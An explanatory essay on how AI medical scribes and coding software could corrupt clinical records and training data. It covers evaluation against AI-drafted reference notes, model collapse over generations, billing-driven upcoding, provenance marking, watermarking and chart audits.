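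Suppose ten facts from a visit belong in the note. An old AI scribe records eight of them and adds one false statement. The doctor adds one missing fact but overlooks the other and the false statement, so the signed note has nine true statements and one false one. A hospital later uses that note as the reference to compare a new tool, which records all ten facts and nothing false, with an exact copy of the old scribe. The hospital scores both with F1, as Ambience did for its coding model, but counts statements instead of codes.

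| Tool | Statements | F1 after a light review | F1 after a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tool | 10 true | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Copy of the old scribe | 8 true, 1 false | 0.95 | 0.84 |

The perfect tool loses the comparison after the light review because the reference still contains the old scribe's mistakes. It wins if the doctor has removed the false statement and added both missing facts. The example is invented, and the size of the effect in practice depends on how many errors survive review and how similar the tools are.

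Scores based on wording favour the old tool even when both notes are equally accurate, because the reference began as its draft. In the telehealth company's study, Morse and colleagues trained a small model to shorten the scribe's text, using about 130,000 drafts paired with their edited versions. Its output was 17% shorter than the original drafts and less repetitive, and its BERTScore fell from 0.97 to 0.92. The model also dropped some statements about symptoms the patient did not have, which can matter for a diagnosis. The fall in BERTScore is hard to interpret because the score does not separate the effect of removing clutter from that of losing medical facts.

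Scoring against a reference note can also reward guessing. If the doctor adds a laboratory result that the scribe never received, a tool that invents a plausible result may match the reference by luck, while one that omits the result will miss it. Jeong and colleagues found additions in more than 45% of edited notes, so this is a practical concern for anyone who scores scribes against signed notes.

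Using an AI judge instead may not solve the problem. Morse and colleagues asked three models to compare their scribe's notes with expert-written ones for 32 mock visits, and the models preferred the scribe's notes in 84% to 100% of comparisons. The Veterans Health Administration study, which tested 11 other scribes, favoured the human-written notes. The tools and criteria differed, so the disagreement does not prove that AI judges favour AI writing. But a developer who saw only the AI judges' preferences would have had no reason to look for missing facts.

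## Training new models on notes written by older ones

A hospital that scores a new AI scribe against notes drafted by an old one may buy the wrong product. A developer who trains the new scribe on those notes may also pass on the old tool's mistakes, and the new scribe's notes may later be used to train another model.

Companies have begun to train new models on scribe output. Included Health, for example, trained its note-shortening model on output from its own scribe. This was one round of such training, and the data included clinicians' corrections. Researchers have simulated many more rounds, usually without corrections and mostly with ordinary text or images.

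### Model collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known account of the problem. Model collapse is a decline over successive generations of models as each generation's output pollutes the training data of the next. The models first lose rare cases, and later their output has little variety and little resemblance to the original data.

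Rare cases disappear first because of chance. Suppose a developer trains a model on 5,000 radiology reports, one of which mentions a rare tumour. If the model learns every frequency perfectly and writes 5,000 new reports, on average one will mention the tumour, but there is a 37% chance that none will. If none does, a model trained only on those reports never sees the tumour, and no later model in the chain can recover it. Chance could also produce two or three mentions, but a later batch can undo that increase.

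Shumailov and colleagues showed that if each generation of models learns only from the previous generation's output, the models will eventually produce a single case repeatedly, even if each one fits its data perfectly. Real models also make errors, which add to the loss of variety.

Researchers tested the effect of training models on text written by earlier models. They started with Meta's small language model OPT-125m and trained it further (fine-tuned it) on Wikipedia text. That model then generated a dataset of the same size to train the next model. The researchers measured perplexity, which shows how poorly a model predicts the next token of a text. A perplexity of 34 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

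The model trained on real text had a perplexity of 34. Later generations scored 20 to 28 points worse, although they still learned part of the task. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

### Keeping the old data

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, a reply to an earlier version of that research, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argued that most experiments had unrealistically replaced the earlier data with each generation's output, whereas new text on the internet is added to the old. They trained small language models on children's stories both ways. Error rose with each generation when new text replaced the old, but stayed level or fell when new text was added to the original stories.

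They also proved a result for a simple statistical model, linear regression. If E is the error of the first model, the error after n generations is:

- E × n, if each generation's data replaces the last
- E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), if the data accumulates

The sum in brackets never exceeds about 1.64. After ten generations, the error is ten times E if each new batch replaces the old data, and about 1.55 times E if the batches accumulate. Accumulation limits the error because the tenth batch makes up only a tenth of the dataset, so its errors have little effect.

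Accumulating synthetic data works only if the original data stays in the training set. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained on growing datasets made only of synthetic text, the models still got worse, though more slowly. Their image models also lost some quality when data accumulated. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender but no longer seemed to include minor details such as glasses. A rare diagnosis in a medical dataset is closer to a minor detail than to a major feature, so it could be lost in the same way.

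Synthetic data can do harm even when the error is limited. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulating too much of it can leave the final model worse than one trained on real data alone. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes another remedy, adding new real data in every round.

Medical datasets can add new records to old ones or replace the old ones. Epic's Comet was trained on records going back to 2012, so any codes influenced by AI were added to a decade of older ones. A developer who uses only the last two years of records, perhaps because drugs and coding rules have changed, comes closer to replacing the old data.

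### Predictions that change a patient's care

A medical model can also affect its own future training data without writing any text. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that wrongly predicts that a very ill patient will die. The doctor trusts the prediction and offers palliative care instead of treatment, and the patient dies. The record then appears to confirm the prediction, and the next version of the model is trained on that record.

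When a model's prediction of death changes a patient's care and the patient dies as a result, the record of the death is accurate. In model collapse, the patient's illness stays the same and only the description of it gets worse. A developer could detect the errors in the description by checking the patient's scans or blood results, but those would not show what would have happened under different treatment.

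Adam and colleagues simulated the loop on 31,269 intensive care stays, about 10% of which ended in death. They set the model to raise false alarms for 20% of the patients who survived. Whenever the simulated doctor trusted a false alarm, the simulation changed that patient's recorded outcome to death before updating the model. Of every 1,000 patients, about 100 died and 180 survivors triggered false alarms, so if the doctor always trusted the model, the records would show about 280 deaths instead of 100.

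When doctors fully trusted the model, its false alarm rate kept rising with each update. In one test the AUROC stayed stable, so a developer who monitored only that score would have missed the problem. Retraining on the latest year alone was among the worst ways to update. Retraining on all the data slowed the rise, as did having doctors who sometimes ignored the model. The best of the three remedies tested was to remove every patient the model had flagged from the training data before retraining. Adam and colleagues call their study a worst-case analysis, and it assumes that only false alarms can change an outcome.

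Billing prompts work much like these simulated false alarms, though they don't necessarily affect care. When a doctor accepts a doubtful prompt for anaemia, the record then matches the prompt, and a coding model trained on that record would learn to prompt for anaemia in similar patients.

### Four generations of AI-written notes

*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed medical experiment on collapse. The researchers fine-tuned a general-purpose language model on real clinical documents. This model, generation 0, generated as many synthetic documents as it had trained on. For generation 1, the researchers fine-tuned the original general-purpose model on only the synthetic documents. They repeated the procedure up to generation 4.

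Every generation started from the same model, so the decline must come from the data. If training had continued on one model from generation to generation, the repeated training might have caused the decline.

One test used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and 790 notes from several hospital specialties. The table shows how many different medical terms and tokens the notes contained, and the models' perplexity on real notes.

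| Notes | Different medical terms | Different tokens | Perplexity on real notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real notes | 656 | 18,970 | 17 |
| Synthetic, generation 1 | 464 | 18,258 | 81 |
| Synthetic, generation 2 | 379 | 10,988 | 214 |
| Synthetic, generation 3 | 303 | 7,494 | 440 |
| Synthetic, generation 4 | 222 | 5,850 | 787 |

The first synthetic notes had lost almost a third of the medical terms, which was more than two-fifths of the eventual loss. Their total vocabulary had barely changed, so a developer who checked only its size would have seen little wrong.

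The models also became very good at predicting their own output. In a related test on radiology reports, the fourth-generation model had a perplexity of 1.08 on text it had written and 211.5 on real reports. A badly damaged model could therefore look excellent if developers test it on recent records written by similar software.

### Reports that miss what the X-ray shows

An AI scribe works from a conversation, so it might seem safer than a model that writes notes from nothing. In a similar test by He and colleagues, a model that combined an image reader with the language model Llama 2 learned to write reports for 9,781 chest X-rays. Every generation of the model saw the same real images, but from generation 1 onwards it learned from reports written by the previous model.

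The real images did not prevent the decline. Average detection of five serious findings, such as fluid around the lungs, fell from 80% to 8%. The rate of false reassurance, meaning reports of no acute findings when a serious abnormality is present, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. The share of unique reports fell from 96.2% to 0.9%. The rate of invented findings stayed at about 20%, so the models became worse mainly by omitting real findings.

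Some other figures in the paper conflict. The combined safety score fell from 0.843 to 0.381, a drop of 55%, but the text gives the drop as 70%. The share of X-rays that the first model called normal is 40.1% in the text and 60% in a figure caption. Detection of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) falls from 82% to 30% in one passage, but in another the share of images in which the models reported it rises from 34.2% to 95.2%.

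He et al. attribute the rise in reported pneumothorax to hallucination, but it may come from the way they counted. To score serious findings, they searched reports for keywords and checked the 30 characters before each one for a negation. In a stock sentence such as "No focal consolidation, pleural effusion, or pneumothorax", the "No" comes 45 characters before the last word, so the search would wrongly count that normal report as finding a collapsed lung. If they used the same search to measure pneumothorax, this would explain why the share of reports mentioning it and the share calling the X-ray normal both ended at 95.2%. The finding that the reports became nearly identical does not depend on this search, so it is more reliable than the rates for individual diseases.

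### What physicians had to rewrite

He and colleagues also asked two physicians to edit 100 AI-written discharge summaries until they were fit to use. Four generations of the model had each written one summary for each of 25 patients, and the physicians did not know which generation had written which.

| Model's training data | Text the physicians changed | AI text they kept |
|---|---|---|
| Real summaries | 56.8% | 59.1% |
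| AI summaries, one round | 65.4% | 47.7% |
| AI summaries, two or three rounds | 87.6% on average | under 22% |

Even the model trained on real summaries performed poorly, whereas physicians in the Davis pilot changed a median of only 9.0% of the words. The two studies used different measures and documents, but the gap is wide enough to show that the experiment started with a much weaker tool than hospitals now buy.

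He and colleagues conclude that informal review would fail, because fluent and confident text could slip past a hurried doctor. Their test cannot show this, because they asked the physicians to correct every summary, and the physicians rewrote most of the worst ones. A vendor whose drafts needed that much rewriting would probably lose its customers before it trained another generation of models. Early degradation is harder to notice, because a note can read well and still omit a rare finding. Evidence on how carefully clinicians review ordinary drafts is mixed.

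### Mixing real reports back in

The same researchers tested three remedies with GPT-2 and radiology reports. In the first, each generation trained on 5,000 reports, of which 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% were real. In the second, they used only synthetic reports but increased the number to 25,000 by generation 4. In the third, which they call quality-aware filtering, a separate language model measured how similar each report was to real ones. The researchers kept the synthetic reports that most resembled real ones and favoured the most unusual real reports, which are more likely to contain rare findings.

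| Training data | Perplexity on real reports at generation 4 |
|---|---|
| No real reports | 211.5 |
| No real reports, five times as many synthetic ones | 346.6 |
| 25% real | 8.19 |
| 25% real, with filtering | 8.09 |
| 50% real | 6.81 |
| 75% real | 6.21 |

The starting model's perplexity was about 5.4, judging by the ratios in the paper, so by this measure 25% real data prevented nearly all of the damage, and adding more helped much less. The differences between 25%, 50% and 75% are also small compared with the spread in the results, since the figure for 25% has a standard deviation of 5.17.

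Real data did less to keep the reports varied. With 25% real data, the fourth-generation model used 43 different words, fewer than the 62 used by the model trained on no real reports since generation 0. Filtering raised this to 93, which is still a tiny vocabulary for a radiologist. A model can apparently keep its ability to read real reports while writing very repetitive ones, so a developer would need to test both.

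He and colleagues recommend that at least 50–75% of the training data be real. The perplexity results alone would not justify so high a threshold, and the recommendation relies partly on their tests with X-ray images. Image generators trained only on synthetic images increased the share of male patients from 53.2% to 69.5% over four generations. When half the images were real, the share was 52.6%, but a higher proportion of real images did not always improve the balance.

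Developers can mix in human-written notes only if the records identify them. Shih has therefore proposed a Data Purity Standard that would watermark AI-written text.

### How closely the experiment resembles a hospital

The main runs by He and colleagues left out most of what would slow the decline in practice. No clinician corrected the training data, no new human-written notes were added, and each generation's output entirely replaced the earlier data. The researchers acknowledge that contamination may be more gradual in the real world.

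Human-written notes are still common in hospitals. In the American Medical Association's survey, about 28% of doctors used AI for documentation. If AI drafted the same share of new notes, people would still draft more than 70%, which is close to the highest proportion of real data that He and colleagues tested. Datasets that go back many years would contain an even higher share of human-written notes. The share could be much lower at a single health system such as UCSF, where most physicians use an AI scribe, and a company that trains on its own scribe's notes might have almost no human-written ones.

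The models were also small and the datasets limited. GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and the clinical-note test had only 632 training notes. The researchers also ran their procedure on Qwen3-8B, a newer model with 8 billion parameters, using 1,000 records of glaucoma patients in Beijing. This model failed in a different way. The number of different words rose from 11,195 to 37,456, while the terms that distinguish types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent. The larger model still lost clinical detail, but this result does not show how the strongest commercial models would perform if trained on millions of notes.

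The text-generation settings may also have sped up the loss. The X-ray model used beam search, which favours the most probable wording, and for a chest X-ray that is often a statement that nothing is wrong. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that language models declined faster when their sampling settings favoured likely words. Some of the missing findings may therefore be due to how the models generated text rather than what they had learned.

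The experiment is more realistic in one respect, because the model received patient-specific input. This did not stop the decline, either with the X-rays or in a test where the model wrote discharge instructions from each patient's diagnoses and medicines. Useful instructions, such as when to take a drug or return to hospital, fell from 7.89 to 1.18 per 1,000 words. A scribe also gets new information from the conversation at each visit, but that may not help if it learned from its training notes to leave such information out.

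He and colleagues also studied a single line of models, each learning from the one before. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) argues that real AI systems contaminate one another's data, much as an infection spreads between two populations. A pooled medical dataset might contain notes from several vendors' scribes, so one vendor's error could reach a competitor's model. Pooling could also help, because a finding that one scribe regularly omits may appear in another's notes.

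### Erased findings and added diagnoses

Repeated training on AI text removed findings in these experiments, but billing pressure appears to add them, as with the doubtful anaemia codes at the hospital system that a Blue Cross plan audited. If the same records passed through several generations of models, the two effects might cancel out or combine to make the data worse.

Model collapse and billing-driven coding would probably not cancel out across a whole dataset, because they affect different diagnoses. Collapse removes rare findings first, while billing incentives most favour software that looks for diagnoses that pay and that many patients might plausibly have. Suppose 10,000 hospital records include 800 true cases of anaemia and 10 of a rare tumour. Billing prompts could double the anaemia codes to 1,600 while repeated training removed the tumour. The average number of diagnoses per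 patient would go up, which might look like better documentation despite the loss of the tumour cases.

The effects could balance for a single diagnosis and still leave individual records wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 women have anaemia. A model omits the diagnosis for 20 of them, and a billing prompt adds it for 20 women who are well. The records still show 50 cases, so a researcher who counts them would not notice the errors, but a model trained on those records to recognize anaemia would learn from 40 wrong labels.

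In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) analysed loops in which people choose the outputs they like and the next model trains on those choices. In their theory, seeing the outputs also gradually changes what people like. If the training data consists only of chosen outputs, small initial biases grow until one option dominates. With enough outside reference data, the loop reaches the same stable outcome wherever it starts. The researchers suggest choosing that data to steer the outcome.

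*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports a related experiment with small pictures of objects and animals. People preferred pictures of airplanes, so the model produced more airplanes each round. When the researchers simulated someone deliberately distorting the selection, a limited amount of real data was not enough to correct the distortion.

Billing could select training data in a similar way. Doctors might accept prompts for diagnoses that pay and ignore the rest, and a vendor might then train on the accepted ones. The model would offer more of those diagnoses, and doctors might come to see them as normal wording. Insurers could counteract this if they rejected unsupported codes and the vendor removed those codes from its training data. The two studies of selection used neither medical records nor payments, so they support the possibility of such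 a loop but do not estimate its strength.

The closest medical work is theoretical. *Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems* (Stummer, 2026) describes how billing can distort records and how AI trained on them may amplify the distortion. In its example, a German family doctor sees a patient whose blood pressure is slightly raised but does not yet need drugs. The doctor records the code for essential hypertension because it is the closest match and justifies the monitoring visit. In a database, the patient then looks the same as someone with clear hypertension. A model trained on such records could suggest the same code for another borderline patient, and that record could be used to train a later model.

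Stummer reports no experiment, and no published study appears to have tested billing pressure and repeated training together. Researchers could test the combination by repeating He and colleagues' procedure with two changes. In each generation, software would add a fixed set of high-paying diagnoses to some of the notes, and clinicians would review a portion of them before the next round of training. The researchers could then count how many true diagnoses had disappeared and how many false ones remained.

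### A toy model of prompts and review

Simple arithmetic can show how much the quality of review might matter. This is an illustration with invented numbers and not an estimate for any hospital. Let f be the share of notes that contain an unsupported diagnosis. Each new model reproduces such diagnoses at the rate it saw in training and also adds one to a share a of the notes that would otherwise have none. Reviewers then correct a share r of the affected notes. The share in the next generation's training data is:

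f(next) = (1 − r)(f + a(1 − f))

Suppose the first model is trained on notes with no unsupported diagnoses, each model adds an unsupported diagnosis to 5% of the notes that would otherwise have none, and reviewers correct 10% of the affected notes. Of every 1,000 notes the first model writes, 50 have an unsupported diagnosis, and 45 still do after review. A second model trained on the reviewed notes reproduces these errors at the same rate, 45 per 1,000, and adds about 48 more. About 83 of the 93 remain after review.

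| Share that reviewers correct | After 1 generation | After 4 | After 10 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5% | 4.5% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 14.4% | 24.6% | 31.0% |
| None | 5.0% | 18.5% | 40.1% | 100% |

The software adds diagnoses at the same rate in every row, so the rows differ only because of review. The share settles at about 5% if reviewers correct half the affected notes, and at about 31% if they correct a tenth. In the first generation the gap is only two percentage points, so a hospital that checked its notes once, soon after installing the software, might not see how much the quality of review would matter later.

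Adding human-written notes to the training data would also lower the final share of notes with unsupported diagnoses. If reviewers still corrected only 10% of the affected notes, and half of each generation's training data were human notes with no unsupported diagnoses, the share would settle at about 8% instead of 31%. If a quarter were human notes, it would settle at about 13%. Human notes contain errors too, so the real benefit would be smaller.

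The toy model can also include collapse, by assuming that each new model fails to reproduce 20% of the diagnoses in its training data, whether true or not. With 10% correction and no human notes, unsupported diagnoses would then settle at about 14% instead of 31%. But after four generations, only 41% of the original true diagnoses would remain unless reviewers restored the missing ones.

The value of r is the hardest to estimate. It could differ between diagnoses, because a doctor is more likely to notice an invented transplant than a plausible case of mild anaemia. It could also be lower for diagnoses that increase payment, since some clinicians edit their notes to support billing. The Davis pilot can't be used to estimate r because it did not check the signed notes. Hospitals that keep recordings could measure r by comparing a sample of drafts and signed notes with the recordings.

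## Keeping medical records usable as training data

A developer who wants to add human-written notes to a training set, or keep an old AI scribe's mistakes out of a reference set, needs to know which notes the software drafted. The main US standard for exchanging health records has no field that records this.

### Marking what the software wrote

HL7, an international body that sets standards for health data, is drafting a common way to mark AI's contribution. Its draft guide, *AI Transparency on FHIR*, covers FHIR, a format in which record systems exchange separate items such as a note, a blood result or a diagnosis. Software must attach the label "Artificial Intelligence asserted" to every item that AI influenced in any way. It may also attach a fuller provenance record, which names the AI system and its version, lists the prompt and patient data the system received, and identifies anyone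 who reviewed the output. If a vendor discovered that one version of its scribe had invented diagnoses, a hospital with these fuller records could find every note that version had drafted.

The label alone is much less detailed. It does not show how much of a note AI wrote or whether a clinician reviewed it, so a note with one AI-written sentence gets the same label as a draft that nobody read. Software can also label a single field within an item, so a hospital could label a D62 code (acute blood loss anaemia) that coding software proposed, even if the doctor typed the note by hand. It is less clear whether the label should apply when a doctor types "acute blood loss anemia" after reading a prompt, because HL7's definition covers any influence by AI but a person wrote the words.

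The guide is still a draft. In August, its developers were debating whether to make the label compulsory, according to Health Samurai's *AI Transparency on FHIR walkthrough* (2026), the notes of an online meeting. The current version makes it compulsory. At the meeting, the developer Malte Sussdorff described using the guide in two German practices with about ten doctors. His software transcribes speech, disguises the patient's identity, and has a language model propose entries for the record. When the doctor approves an entry, the software saves it with its provenance.

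Sussdorff said the work took about a day, so marking may take little work in a small, modern product. His account does not show how much work it would take in a large hospital with older systems, or whether the marks help anyone train a better model. The draft also has no guidance for chains of AI tools, such as a scribe followed by coding software. Sussdorff's team saves the transcript as a separate item with its own provenance to keep a record of each step.

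### What US rules and vendors provide

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the federal certification programme for EHR software, publishes the standard list of data for exchange. ONC's *United States Core Data for Interoperability Version 7* (2026) includes fields for an item's author, the author's role and organization, and the time. The author can be a device, so a hospital could in principle list its AI scribe. The 31 new or heavily revised items in this version include one for the source of an immunization record but none for AI-drafted text. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) had asked in April for better provenance.

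In October ONC removed a related requirement. Since January 2025, certified record systems that offered predictive tools, such as sepsis alerts, had been required to give users 31 facts about each tool, including the data it was trained on and how its developers validated it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post, summarizes ONC's reasons, which were that clinicians rarely opened the information, compliance discouraged investment, and other federal rules already covered the safety of algorithms. Most public comments opposed the change, and some pointed out that the real readers were hospitals' purchasing and safety teams.

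The requirement concerned predictive tools and did not mark AI-written text in notes, but it gave hospitals a way to ask whether a sepsis model had learned from billing codes. From late December, hospitals that want this information will have to require it in their contracts. The government expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion, mostly in developers' compliance and testing costs (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). Four months earlier, health organizations had asked the same department for help evaluating AI tools (Olsen, 2026, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*).

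EHR vendors could mark the source of a note's text without a federal rule. Epic released a built-in scribe, AI Charting, in February. Because Epic's software produces both the draft and the final note, the company could store them together. It already tracks the templates and earlier notes used in each new note.

Keeping the AI draft alongside the final note shows what the clinician changed, which a label cannot show. The studies of clinicians' edits at Davis and Irvine depended on such pairs, so the method is workable. However, a lawyer could use the draft to show that a doctor had left a mistake in place, so hospitals may prefer to delete it.

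Saving an AI's output as well as the final decision makes it possible to calculate how often human reviewers overrule it. Medicare saved both in a pilot where AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit, summarized by Nonalgorithmic, show that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests and that 84% had approval after human review. Reviewers therefore approved more than half of the requests the AI had not.

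### When someone edits or copies marked text

Suppose an AI scribe drafts the note about the woman with a haemoglobin of 9.5 after giving birth, and her doctor rewrites half of it. Another doctor pastes the sentence about anaemia into a discharge summary typed by hand. The first note keeps its AI label, although half the words are the doctor's. The summary contains an AI-written sentence but has no label unless the record system tracks pasting. The insurance claim lists D62 without showing where the diagnosis came from.

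Watermarks could solve part of this problem. *Clinical Model Autophagy* (Shih, 2026), a viewpoint article, proposes a Data Purity Standard under which hospitals would mark every AI-assisted entry with a hidden signal in the text or a signature attached to it. Developers could then find those entries and leave them out of training data.

A statistical watermark uses a secret key to divide the possible next words into two halves at each step, and the software nudges the model towards one of them. If the model picks from the favoured half 70% of the time, a 200-word draft would contain about 140 favoured words, compared with about 100 in human writing. A gap that large almost never arises by chance. A pasted 20-word sentence would be hard to identify, because it would contain about 14 favoured words and about 6% of human sentences of that length would contain at least 14. Standard medical phrases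 weaken the signal further, because the model has little choice of words.

The other kind is a digital signature, calculated from the note's text and stored in its metadata. It is lost when someone copies only the text. After an edit, the signature no longer matches the text, so the record system has to sign each new version. Shih expects the software to do all this without any work by the clinician.

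Shih also proposes "Human Vaults", separate stores of final documents written without generative AI, such as pathology reports and signed discharge summaries. Hospital committees would control access and check that the documents represent different groups of patients. Developers could use the vaults to train, correct and test later models.

Vaults would protect against the gradual loss of rare findings when models learn from earlier models' output. They would do much less about billing's influence on notes, because clinicians were writing notes to satisfy payment rules long before generative AI. Shih acknowledges that a mark cannot show whether a statement is correct.

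Shih also notes that hospitals would have to refit old and incompatible systems, developers would have less data, and older records could preserve past prejudices about some groups of patients. At a health system where 70% of doctors use a scribe, new notes for the vault would come mostly from the other 30%, who may treat different kinds of patients. Shih calls the proposal exploratory and reports no test of it.

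### Auditing notes and codes

Auditors have to determine whether both marked and unmarked statements are true. Dai and colleagues propose that hospitals compare the audio of randomly chosen visits with the signed notes. This would expose invented statements and omissions, but not a doubtful diagnosis that the doctor said aloud because it had appeared as a suggestion on screen. A correct finding could also look unsupported if the doctor saw it but never mentioned it.

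Such checks are impossible where the scribe keeps no recording. A hospital could ask patients for permission to keep recordings of one visit in a hundred, which would limit the privacy risk. But patients who agreed might differ from those who refused. Dai and colleagues report no results from such audits.

Auditors can check codes without audio by comparing them with clinical criteria. Suppose a developer has records of 10,000 births, 2,000 of them coded D62, and wants to use the code as a label. A doctor draws 100 of the 2,000 charts at random and applies criteria fixed in advance: haemoglobin of at least 11.0 g/dL before the birth and below 10.0 afterwards. Twenty charts meet the criteria. The estimate is that 20% of the codes are valid, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 29%, or about 270 to 580 of the 2,000 women.

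The developer can conclude that D62 is a poor label in these records, because about seven in ten codes fail the criteria even at the top of the range. The sample does not show which of the other 1,900 codes are wrong, so the developer cannot correct them individually without more checking.

It also gives no information about the 8,000 women without the code. If the doctor also checks 100 of their charts and finds three that meet the criteria, the interval for that share is about 1% to 8.5%, or 80 to 680 missed cases. There could be more anaemic women without the code than with it.

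At 15 minutes a chart, checking 100 charts takes 25 hours and checking 400 takes 100 hours. If 80 of the 400 met the criteria, the interval would narrow only to about 16% to 24%.

The interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for the choice of criteria or a biased selection of charts. Auditors should therefore publish their criteria and sampling method, which the Blue Cross plan that reviewed postpartum anaemia did not do. They should also check charts from before and after the software was introduced, without knowing which are which, to find out whether the meaning of the code has changed.

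Hospitals have a legal reason to be wary of auditing their records to clean up training data. US law requires them to return Medicare overpayments they identify, so such an audit could lead to repayments.

### Labels from tests and treatments

Developers can avoid some of this checking by building labels from something other than codes. The choice of source can affect how they label the woman whose haemoglobin fell from 12.0 to 9.5, who felt well and whose doctor wrote "will monitor".

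| Rule for labelling anaemia after birth | Her label | Anaemic women the rule misses |
|---|---|---|
| D62 on the claim | Depends on her doctor's wording | Those whose doctors did not write the diagnosis |
| Haemoglobin below 10.0 after birth | Anaemic | Those with no blood test after birth |
| At least 11.0 before birth and below 10.0 after | Anaemic | Those without both tests, and those already anaemic |
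| Iron prescribed | Not anaemic | Those not treated, or who bought iron themselves |
| Blood transfusion | Not anaemic | Nearly all mild and moderate cases |

Labels from blood tests largely remove the influence of wording. Their main weakness is that hospitals differ in which patients they test. If one hospital tests every mother and another tests only those who bled heavily, a developer who counts untested women as healthy will underestimate anaemia at the second hospital. Labelling untested women "unknown" and leaving them out is safer, but the remaining women at the second hospital will then be sicker than average. Billing software could also influence these labels by prompting doctors to order more tests.

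Labels based on treatment depend on doctors' habits and on access to care, so a model trained on them would learn that untreated patients were well. Many conditions, such as migraine and depression, can't be confirmed with a blood test, and claims usually contain no test results. The sepsis studies show that clinical definitions can stay stable when coding changes, but also that a model's score depends heavily on which definition developers choose.

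### Splitting the data by adoption date

Developers cannot detect a change in coding habits with a random test set like Comet's. They could instead train a model on records from before hospitals installed AI tools and test it on later records, using hospitals that never installed the tools as a comparison.

Suppose a model trained on records up to 2022 predicts D62 for 8% of women. In 2025, hospitals without coding software record the code for 8% of women and hospitals with it for 16%, while haemoglobin results are similar at both. The difference suggests that documentation changed at the hospitals with the software, and the model may be no worse at recognizing anaemia than before.

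This design needs the adoption date for each hospital, and preferably for each doctor. UCSF introduced its scribes in stages, so a single date for UCSF would mix notes from users and non-users. Adoption can also coincide with other changes, such as a merger or an insurer's new payment policy. The older records lack recent drugs and guidelines, so a model trained only on them may be out of date for reasons unrelated to billing.

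### Human reference sets and a check for drift

To test AI scribes fairly, developers need reference notes that no scribe helped to write. Clinicians could write these notes from recordings of visits, without seeing a draft. Ideally, two clinicians would write separate notes for each visit, so developers could see how often experts disagree. At half an hour per note, covering 500 visits this way would take 500 hours.

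The Veterans Health Administration's comparison of scribes with clinicians shows that such tests are feasible, although its standardized visits were more orderly than real ones. Human writers also omit things, and a set of 500 visits would include few cases of rare diseases.

Developers can do an easier check with claims alone by comparing the growth of a diagnosis with the growth of its treatment. In the Blue Cross data, the hospitals where D62 grew fastest recorded 5 maternity stays with the code for every stay with a transfusion in 2022 and about 10 in 2025. At the other hospitals, the ratio went from 7.2 to 7.5. A developer who sees a ratio double should check that diagnosis before using it as a label.

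The added diagnoses may still be real but mild. The check can also miss a problem, because a prompt that leads a doctor to write a doubtful diagnosis may also lead the doctor to prescribe iron for it. Diagnoses and iron prescriptions would then both rise while the ratio stayed the same.

### Changing the incentives

These measures leave in place the financial incentive to search charts for well-paid diagnoses, and Dai and colleagues propose several changes aimed at that incentive. Health systems would turn off automatic acceptance and make clinicians actively review each diagnosis and billing element. They would judge vendors by clinical and operational results instead of by higher visit levels or more HCC diagnoses. Policymakers or large health systems could require disclosure of AI-drafted content and certify tools that meet standards for documentation quality. Insurers would test whether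 care was medically necessary and publish their criteria for cutting claims, with a right of appeal.

Actively confirming each diagnosis takes time, which hospitals buy scribes to save. Clinical results such as fewer complications depend on much besides the note and may take years to appear. A hospital could use a more direct measure, such as the number of unsupported diagnoses per 100 audited notes, but it would have to pay for the audits. Dai and colleagues do not report a trial of any of these proposals.

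Hospitals and vendors can object that many added diagnoses are real, and Dai and colleagues partly agree. They note that insurers do not pay for scribes directly, so providers depend on accurate coding to cover the cost. They add that fuller records might lead to earlier treatment, and they want audits to avoid penalizing complete notes. GAO warns that small practices and under-resourced hospitals may be unable to afford the tools. Audits and certification would raise the price for these providers if vendors passed on the expense.

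Insurers can reply that somebody has to pay for higher billing. Neprash told NIHCM that payers have the means to combat upcoding, though clinicians may resist, and that consumers and taxpayers may face higher costs if payers don't act.

Some of the insurers' remedies would not improve the data. Medicare already reduces payments to Medicare Advantage plans to offset heavier coding. Suppose two plans cover equally sick members, but one codes more thoroughly, so its average risk score is 1.20 and the other's is 1.00. A 10% cut reduces the scores to 1.08 and 0.90. Total spending falls, but the first plan keeps its advantage and the second has a stronger reason to copy it. The extra diagnoses also remain in the records.

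Insurers could weaken the incentive by making payment depend less on documentation. They could pay one price for an uncomplicated vaginal birth whether or not the chart included mild anaemia, and a higher price only for women who needed a transfusion or a longer stay. There would then be little reason for software to search for D62. Hospitals could reasonably object that a single price underpays those with sicker patients, and paying more for transfusions would reward giving blood that a woman might not need. Doctors might also record mild anaemia less often if it no longer affected payment, so developers would still need haemoglobin results to find the women who had it.
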